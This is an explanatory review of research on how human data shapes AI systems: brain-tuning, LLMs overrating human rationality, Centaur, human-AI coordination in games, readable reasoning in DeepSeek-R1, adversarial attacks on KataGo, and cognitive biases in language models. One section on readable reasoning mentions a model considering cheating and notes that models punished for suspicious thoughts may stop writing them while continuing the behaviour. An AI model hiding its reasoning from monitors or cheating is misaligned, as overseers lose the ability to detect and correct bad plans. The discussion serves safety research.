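Results are more encouraging for perception than for moral judgement. Some early work used fMRI to improve programs that recognise objects. Karpov and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Dapello and colleagues, who trained an image model to resemble recordings from the visual system of macaque monkeys. The model also became more like the human brain and harder to fool with images altered to cause mistakes.

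Donoso points to two more recent examples. Moussa and colleagues (2025) used recordings from eight people to improve speech models on tasks that depend on meaning, and Negi and colleagues (2025) used recordings from six people to tune language models in several languages. These small samples suggest that brain-tuning does not need thousands of volunteers.

Any additional training can change a model, so an improvement after brain-tuning doesn't by itself show that the brain data caused it. A good control repeats the training with recordings matched to the wrong parts of the story. Moussa and colleagues ran this control, and the mismatched recordings did not give the same benefit.

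Speech models may gain more from brain recordings than text models do. A model that learns from sound has to represent accents, pitch and background noise, and can do much of its job without representing what a sentence means. Brain recordings from people who understood the sentence could help it represent meaning. A text model already represents meaning fairly well, so the same recordings would add less. If this explanation is right, brain-tuning mainly teaches speech models about meaning, which they could also have learned from text.

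Evidence about preferences is only beginning to appear. Donoso cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used electrical signals recorded from the scalp to bring an image-generation model's outputs closer to people's preferences. Liking a picture is an immediate response, which makes it an easier case than judging whether a medical treatment is worthwhile or a law is fair.

### Models that expect people to be rational

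Psychology experiments cost less than brain scans, and they record how people actually choose, which text often misrepresents. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's real choices with language models' predictions of them. This comparison tests how the models expect people to behave, not whether the models' own answers are biased.

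The choices came from a dataset of more than 13,000 problems, each with two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, and the dataset recorded the share who picked each gamble. The researchers used 9,831 of these problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback. They described each problem to a language model and asked what a participant would choose, sometimes telling it to reason step by step first.

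The researchers then compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices and with the choices that would result from always taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff over many repetitions). The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned before predicting.

| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
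| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always choose the option with the higher expected value, but they often did not. Their choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. If someone takes a certain £450 over an even chance of £1,000, which has an expected value of £500, a model that always predicts the higher-value option will be wrong.

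Reasoning step by step made the predictions much more rational but hardly more accurate. For GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the correlation with expected value from 0.41 to 0.93, but the correlation with people's choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. The researchers' analysis suggests that without this reasoning, the model sometimes made no use of the probabilities. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

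In another experiment, models read descriptions of 47 decisions in which someone picked one group of sweets over others. The models judged how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to what a model of rational choice implies.

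People therefore overrate each other's rationality too. Liu and colleagues think this helps to explain why chatbots seem so human, since a model that predicts sensible behaviour matches what its users expect of each other. They suggest that models may overrate people's rationality partly because they are trained on text such as books and news articles, from which writers and editors have removed mistakes.

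The error matters most when a system infers what someone wants. If a patient refused an operation because of how the risk was worded, a medical adviser that expected people to be rational could conclude that the patient strongly objected to surgery. More data about the patient's choices would not correct this mistake if the adviser interpreted it all the same way.

Liu and colleagues propose two kinds of model. One would meet people's expectations without taking the shortcuts people use to save effort, and the other would simulate people, including those shortcuts. A model that gives medical advice would need some features of both.

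The experiment used gambles with stated odds, which are unlike most decisions, and tested only models from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also didn't ask people to predict the same choices, so they can't say whether the models were worse than people at predicting them.

It is unclear whether the best models of 2026 make the same error. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several generations of language models a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, more advanced models gave more human-like answers, while in tasks about beliefs they frequently gave rational ones. But these were the models' own answers, and a model could answer as people do without predicting that people would answer that way.

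Priyadarshini reports in *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* that such models misjudge how people behave in strategic situations because they expect too much rationality. A standard example is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expected the others to be perfectly rational would all pick 0. If the real average is 36, the winning number is 24, so a player who expects perfect rationality loses. A brief news report is weak evidence, but the finding fits what Liu and colleagues found.

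### Centaur

An obvious remedy is to train a language model on people's choices. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz had already done this with the gambles in 2023, and Liu and colleagues report that the resulting model predicted those choices about as well as earlier machine-learning models built for the purpose. In 2025, Binz, Schulz and many colleagues published a much broader version, called Centaur, in *Nature*.

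Researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning by trial and error, and many other topics. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what happened on each trial and what the participant chose. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. Only errors in predicting the choices counted in training, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters write instructions.

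For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur's average penalty per choice, calculated as in pretraining, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means that Centaur typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and Llama about 56 per cent. The specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments averaged a penalty of 0.56, only slightly better than Llama.

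Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had offered two, and used types of logical reasoning problems that were absent from the training data. Centaur still predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did. Its internal activity also became better at predicting fMRI recordings of people doing a decision task, although it was trained on no brain data. Training on choices alone had therefore produced the kind of change that Karpov and colleagues had tried to produce with scans.

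The improvement over Llama is good evidence that experiments contain information about people that a language model has not learned from text, but weaker evidence that Centaur thinks as people do. A model of human memory should forget when people do, but Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues pointed out that Centaur could recall far longer lists of digits than any person can.

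Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accepted that Centaur predicts choices well but found that it behaved differently from people when it had to produce a whole session by itself. When Centaur predicts a real participant's next choice, its input includes everything the participant has done so far. If someone repeats their previous choice 80 per cent of the time, a model can be right 80 per cent of the time by predicting a repeat, without capturing why the person made the original choice. A model that produces its own session has no real choices to copy, so its errors can accumulate. In the original paper, Binz and colleagues had let Centaur complete a few tasks by itself and reported that it behaved much as people did, so the disagreement is partly about how widely that result holds.

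Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur was using its instructions by changing them. In one test, they replaced the task description with an order to give a particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but on several tasks Centaur kept predicting the choices that participants made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answer sequences that let it do well without understanding the task.

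This matters for any system that relies on such a model to understand people. An AI medical adviser, for example, would be used by patients in situations that no experiment has covered, and it would have to predict their likely reactions from the situation itself. Patterns in earlier answers would help with a patient who has made many similar decisions, but not with one facing a serious operation for the first time.

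## Can systems trained without human data work with people?

Unlike Centaur, which learned from millions of human choices, a system that learns only by self-play has no human data. Such a system can beat people at chess without any information about them, but working with them is harder.

### Why beating people is easier than helping them

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium strategy, which gives a player the best result they can guarantee against any opponent. In a balanced game, a player who follows it at least breaks even on average. Good self-play methods move towards this strategy, so in principle they do not need data on how people play.

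*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why cooperation is different from competition. In the competitive game, the AI picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the option that earns both players 8 points if the person makes the best reply. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1 point, the worst possible result.

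Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to their own left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and score 10 points each. Otherwise they collide and score nothing.

| | Second cook keeps left | Second cook keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First cook keeps left | 10 each | 0 each |
| First cook keeps right | 0 each | 10 each |

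Suppose two pairs of agents train separately by self-play. Pair A happens to settle on keeping left and pair B on keeping right. Each pair scores 10 every time, and no agent has a reason to change, because switching sides alone would cause a collision. But when an agent from pair A meets one from pair B, they score 0 every time. More self-play would not help, since each pair already has a perfect score.

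Most tasks involve many such choices. If a task had five, and each pair settled each one at random, agents from different pairs would agree on all five in only one of every 32 meetings on average (1/2⁵).

### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The team earns 20 points for each delivery. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and used some of the recordings to train a simple imitation of a human player. They then used reinforcement learning to train one agent with this imitation as its partner. They trained other agents through self-play or with a population of other learning agents.

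Sixty people each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. In three kitchens, teams scored higher with the agent that had practised with the human imitation than with any other agent. In the remaining two, they scored about as high with it as with the best of the others. The advantage was smaller than in simulations, perhaps because people adapted to the agents' habits.

Some of those habits were very rigid. In one kitchen, the self-trained agents used only the top pot, and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

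The imitation might have helped only because its erratic behaviour gave its partner practice in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might recover much of the lost performance without human data.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the training partners instead. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play so that the agents could develop different habits. They kept three copies of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training, to represent players of different skill. A final agent then learned to work with all 96 copies.

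In games with 114 people, this agent's teams delivered more soup than teams with self-trained agents or with an agent trained with an imitation of a person. People also preferred it as a partner. Practising with the less skilled copies was essential. When paired with an imitation of a person, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries on average, compared with 4.7 for a version of the agent that had practised only with fully trained partners.

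The result is strong evidence that human data is unnecessary in this game. It is weaker evidence that variety is better than a good model of people, because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the imitation. Their method also requires a known reward. The agent was trained from the start to deliver soup, whereas a household robot would have to find out what its owner wanted for dinner.

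### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy leaves much more room for incompatible habits. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all reveal their orders at the same time. Only one can win outright, but players need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack that player orders.

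In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

The results were different in the seven-player game, where equally good players would average 14.3 per cent, or one-seventh, of the points. DORA scored 11.0 per cent when it played alone against six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games. A single SearchBot scored only 1.1 per cent against six DORAs. DORA had apparently learned a style that worked very well among its own copies but poorly elsewhere. Even two DORAs from separate training runs were incompatible. One scored 7.5 per cent alone against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 per cent in the reverse match.

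The following year, much of the same team tried holding an agent close to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human players. They then gave each player in the agent's calculations the goal of maximising

expected score − λ × D

Here D is the divergence between the player's choices and the imitation's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. The same kind of penalty, with β in place of λ, keeps a language model close to its pretrained base.

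Suppose people choose a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and an odd one 10 per cent of the time. The familiar move has an expected score of 0.20 and the odd one 0.25. If the other players' choices stay fixed, a player with this goal picks the odd move about 15 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94 per cent of the time when λ is 0.01.

Lowering λ makes an agent stronger but less predictable, because it moves further from human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues handled this trade-off by having their agent, Diplodocus, use different values for predicting play and for choosing its own moves. When it predicts what everyone might do, it assumes that players' λ varies from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some keep fairly close to human habits and others mainly pursue points. For its own moves after the first turn, it uses 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to choose the best reply. Diplodocus therefore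 uses human data mainly to model the other players.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The table ranks the agents among the 43 players, human or AI, who played at least five games. BRBot had learned the best replies to the human imitation.

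| Agent | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

Each agent played only 50 games, so the scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing who was who, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

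Starting from human data was not enough by itself. Another agent began with networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play without the penalty, and became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In a mixed group of AI agents it scored 15 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for Diplodocus-Low. Language models could lose human conventions in the same way if nothing in their reinforcement learning preserves them.

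### Recent work on unfamiliar partners

The card game Hanabi is a purer test of conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and share a score of up to 25, so they depend on each other's hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, a convention that a person would have no way of guessing.

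*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using test partners trained on a large collection of human games. The table gives the main results for two players.

| Method | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to a human imitation, large dataset | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
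| Best reply to a human imitation, small dataset | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Varied self-trained partners | None | 14.01 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |

Off-belief learning discourages private codes. It starts with agents that take each hint at face value and builds more advanced play from there. Its score shows that a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions can do better than one that uses a small amount of human data. A large amount of human data still gave the best result, though it probably helped that the test partners had learned from the same dataset.

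Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model pretrained on a lot of human text but with no special training in Hanabi. It scored 5.43 on average, or 9.91 when its instructions described human players' conventions. In three-player games it did better than the other methods that had at most the small dataset, but that comparison did not include off-belief learning. R1 is an old model by 2026 standards and played only 100 games, but its results suggest that pretraining on human text does not by itself make a system a good partner.

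The test partners were programs, and programs that imitate people can be misleading. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that the models of human players used in *Overcooked* did not cover the full range of human behaviour.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, followed Carroll and colleagues' suggestion of training in many kitchens. They began with a game much like the one in the corridor, in which two agents score only if they go to different goal squares. Agents trained by self-play with the squares in fixed positions did badly with unfamiliar partners. An agent trained with positions that changed from game to game scored 0.931 with an unfamiliar partner, where perfect adaptation would score 0.955.

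Jha and colleagues then trained an agent by self-play on randomly generated *Overcooked* kitchens. In games with people, it scored higher than agents trained with varied partners, and people rated it the most cooperative of the agents tested. An agent can't rely on always using the top pot when the next kitchen may have its pots side by side, so it has to learn something more general.

Training an agent in varied surroundings does not remove every private habit. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With a new partner and new goal positions, an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as one trained with varied partners as well as varied surroundings. The higher-scoring agent also learned to predict what would happen next in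 the game, which requires some idea of what its partner is about to do.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play *Overcooked* in two kitchens with six types of agent. Teams scored highest with the agent that had trained on both kinds of variety, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The comparison did not include an agent trained with a model that imitates people, so it cannot show whether human data would have helped.

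Other recent methods did well with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates variety by making parts of a game off limits during training. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that models its partner's strategy. In a study with 119 participants, the agent earned higher team scores than two alternatives.

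*Overcooked* may make cooperation look easier than it is. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for testing cooperation with strangers. Agents often fail in the original because a partner's slightly different timing leads to a position they have never seen, and training on more positions can fix that. Clashing conventions are harder to fix. An agent trained in generated kitchens can learn to step round whoever is in its way, but it can't learn there that a cook who calls "behind" is asking it to stand still.

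### Reasoning that people can read

Language is the most important convention. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents left to invent their own language would almost certainly not invent English. A system pretrained on human text already has a human language, but further training can cause it to drift away from that language.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained language model's reasoning, without first showing it worked examples. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and an automatic check scored them. Training then compared each answer's score with the group's average. If four of ten answers were correct and earned 1 point each, the average would be 0.4. The correct answers would be 0.6 above average, so training would make them more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

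This worked very well for mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the model's accuracy rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. But its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched languages mid-answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, traces the mixing to the base model's pretraining in several languages, especially English and Chinese. The reward depended on the answer and its format. A correct solution in a mix of English and Chinese earned the same reward as one in clear English, so training did not encourage readable reasoning.

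DeepSeek brought back human guidance to make its next model, R1. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1-Zero generated some of these examples, which people then filtered and corrected, and that the exact mixture is unknown.

Reinforcement learning then resumed with an extra reward for keeping to one language. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) defines this reward as the share of words in the intended language, so if that language was English, a 200-word solution with 150 English words would score 0.75. Later stages trained the model on about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of writing and other tasks, then used more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless.

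The human examples seem to have improved more than style. DeepSeek reported better performance than R1-Zero's after adding them, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). By contrast, *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) reports that the language reward reduced reasoning performance somewhat. This drop is a small sign that Silver and Sutton may have been right to expect systems that learn how to think by trial and error to move away from human language.

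Readable reasoning helps safety because overseers can check it for bad plans. But a reward for using English words does not make the reasoning clear or complete. The model that kept repeating "they parted illusions" while it considered cheating was using ordinary English, but its meaning was hard to understand.

In 2026, developers generally reported that written reasoning still helped them catch bad behaviour, but that they could not treat it as a full account of why a model acted as it did. A model can leave out something that influenced its answer, or do part of the work without writing it down. If developers punish a model for writing suspicious thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them but continue the behaviour. Human examples can keep a model's reasoning readable, but overseers still need other evidence that the reasoning is honest.

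### Go programs that lose to strange play

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a reliable way to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program that learned by self-play. The researchers trained a second program solely to defeat it. This attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. It has this weakness even though self-play should be safest in a game such as Go, where a player needs no conventions in common with the opponent.

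The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made the attacks less effective but did not stop them. A retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker, which built a larger ring, still won 56 per cent of its games against the May version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

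These defeats are consistent with the theory of zero-sum games, whose guarantee applies only to a player who has found the equilibrium strategy. Real programs come close to that strategy in the positions they meet during self-play, but can be badly wrong elsewhere. DORA had the same weakness in two-player Diplomacy. It beat top human players, but an opponent trained to exploit it won about 90 per cent of the time. When DORA searched for additional moves during play, the opponent still won about 86 per cent of the time.

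Records of human games would probably have done little to prevent this, even though *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes the shapes in these attacks as easy for a person to handle. Strong players seldom build such rings and rarely let an opponent surround one unnoticed, so a program that imitated them would have few examples of the danger to learn from. Image classifiers learn from human labels, but a doctored picture of a gorilla can still fool them.

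People avoid the trap because they understand that a group of stones with no free points next to it is lost, whatever its shape. A program might learn this rule from written explanations, or from practice on rings of many shapes. To test whether human data makes a difference, researchers could train two otherwise identical Go programs, one with human games and commentary and one without, and then train an attacker against each.

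## Which human biases language models inherit, and what reduces them

Human games and commentary could also teach a Go program human mistakes. The same risk applies on a far larger scale to language models, which learn from so much human writing. But a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model has a cognitive bias, since the model may have misread the question or lacked a fact.

### Testing for a bias

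Researchers isolate a bias by asking a model the same question in two versions, a neutral control and a treatment with an added detail that should not change the answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 30,000 such tests, 1,000 for each of 30 biases. In one anchoring test, the model plays a manager who has to choose what percentage of something to allocate. The treatment version begins with an extra question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent.

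The model answers by picking a numbered option, and its score is

bias score = k × (treatment average − control average) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show. Suppose a model with 11 options picks option 5 on average in the control version and 6.5 after reading the anchor. Its score is 1.5/10, or 0.15. A score of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and a negative score means the model moved away from it.

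Some tests for bias have a correct answer that can be calculated. Suppose a disease affects 1 per cent of people, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 9 who are ill and about 89 who are healthy will test positive, so a positive result means only about a 9 per cent chance of illness. People often guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. *CogBias* (Fan Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only systematic departures from such answers as biases. For questions without a calculable answer, researchers have to choose a standard. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), for example, holds that a model should base its estimate of how long a project will take on how long past projects took.

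Pretraining text contains famous test questions along with their solutions, so a model can answer one correctly from memory and still make the mistake the question tests for in an unfamiliar situation. Testing with new scenarios that have the same logic reduces this problem, at least until they also appear in training data. Comparing a model's answers to two versions of one story also helps, since any memory of the story should affect both.

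A number in a question may be useful evidence, as a seller's asking price is. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore presents the same number either as the output of a random generator, which a good estimator should ignore, or as a figure from a reliable source, which it should use.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views did not hold up.

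### Pretraining sets the pattern

If models get their biases from human text, pretraining should matter more than the fine-tuning that later teaches them to follow instructions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared the two by swapping fine-tuning data between OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had fine-tuned OLMo on a collection of instructions and answers called Tulu-2, and T5 on another called Flan. The resulting models had some opposite biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50.

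Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on each collection three times, because chance alone can alter a model's biases. Each run used a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. The team then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases.

Each model's 32 scores make up a profile, and the distance between two profiles measures how much the models' biases differ. In the table, models that shared a pretrained model had more similar profiles than models that shared fine-tuning data, so the biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data.

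| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

When the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages, the fine-tuning data also had a smaller but detectable effect. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. The random seed also had some effect, but averaging over the three seeds recovered much of each original model's profile, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

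Pretraining therefore seems to set the pattern, although the groups overlap a good deal. Fine-tuning also had an important effect, since T5's belief bias score was −0.03 before it. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out, but they didn't observe this tendency directly.

The experiment also can't show that human text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text. A better test would be to pretrain the same network on different collections of text and fine-tune each copy in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

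### Moral biases stronger than people's

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found considerably stronger biases in language models than in people, which copying people would not by itself explain. Dolan (2025) describes the paper's four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, for example over whether to save water during a drought.

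In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was put. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this yes–no bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. Wording somewhat affected people's answers too, but people did not show this bias.

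A second study, with 474 more people and reworded dilemmas, found both biases in the models again, as did a third that used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In the dilemmas about group interests, the models were more altruistic than people, so they did not exaggerate every human failing.

The final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Since training on human text and human choices was not enough to produce these biases, Cheung and colleagues suspect that the chatbot training caused them.

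This result and the swapping experiment conflict less than they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues asked why fine-tuned models differ from each other, while Cheung and colleagues asked what changed when one model became a chatbot. The fine-tuning also differed, since Itzhak and colleagues trained on example answers, whereas chatbot developers commonly train on people's ratings as well.

Ratings could easily amplify a bias. Advice to stay out of a difficult situation rarely looks reckless, so raters may score it slightly higher than advice to act. Suppose a pretrained model recommends inaction 60 per cent of the time, and inaction receives 0.1 more reward on average than action. If reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and β is the weight of that penalty, training multiplies the odds of inaction by exp(0.1/β). The model would then recommend inaction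 80 per cent of the time if β is 0.1, and 92 per cent of the time if β is 0.05. A rater who sees one answer at a time also can't notice that the model would say "no" to the opposite question. Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases and that developers should test for inconsistent answers directly.

The way a model chooses its answers can have a similar effect. If 60 people in 100 would do nothing, a model that imitates them perfectly gives inaction a probability of 60 per cent. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will recommend inaction every time.

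### Three biases in one word

The yes–no bias may not be a human bias, since people did not share it. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a model could show this bias because it favours the word "no", the option in a particular position, or one kind of verdict. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, using about 1.35 million questions.

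To separate a bias towards the word "no" from a bias towards a position in the list, Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, and varied which answer was listed first. He measured the bias on a scale from −1, the strongest pull towards "no", to 1, the strongest pull towards "yes". Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, and his results imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures the bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures the bias towards the answer listed last.

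Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. This exposed a bias that the first test had missed. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had an ordinary yes–no score of only −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mirrored yes–no questions alone would therefore have placed it among the least biased models. But with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed. This tendency measured 0.42.

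Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It moved the ordinary yes–no score towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. With the most reasoning, all of Opus 5's measured biases were small. When GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned more, its bias towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its bias towards a particular position grew. Its ordinary yes–no score stayed about the same, so that score alone would not have shown either change.

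### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Early results suggested that biases of judgement might disappear as models improved. In 2023, Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3 failed a well-known problem about a woman called Linda. Her description makes her sound like a feminist, and many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Thilo Hagendorff and two colleagues also reported that year that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

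Later work partly supports this optimism. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a 2026 experiment in which GPT-5 made errors like the one about Linda in 18.8 per cent of its judgements, compared with 58.5 per cent for people.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Only anchoring appeared in the human direction. For framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent), all seven models leaned the other way. With so few scenarios per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

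A reversed bias is still a bias, because the answer depends on something irrelevant. For example, a manager should give a failing project the same budget whether or not the company has already spent £1 million on it. The past spending might lead a person to give the project too much and a model to give it too little. The model may overcorrect because its training data contains so many warnings about this mistake, although Kraishan's experiment did not test this.

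Confirmation bias varies widely between recent models, according to *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which tests models that can search for information. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 15.2 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable shift. GPT-5.6 Sol shifted by 42 points, but the two other measures reported with that figure were about as large, so the model may have been sensitive to how the material was presented rather than to whether it confirmed a belief.

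These results make it hard to say that language models in general have human biases. Models share some of these biases, exaggerate others, and sometimes make the opposite mistake, so a developer has to test each model for each bias and repeat the tests when the model changes.

### Warnings and better questions

The simplest remedy is to warn the model in its instructions. Fan Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 on four kinds of bias. Judgement biases included anchoring. Presentation biases made a model's choice between two items depend on their order. Social biases made it rely on stereotypes when a question did not contain the answer. Response biases made it favour the first option in a list of opinions. The three models chose that option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent by chance.

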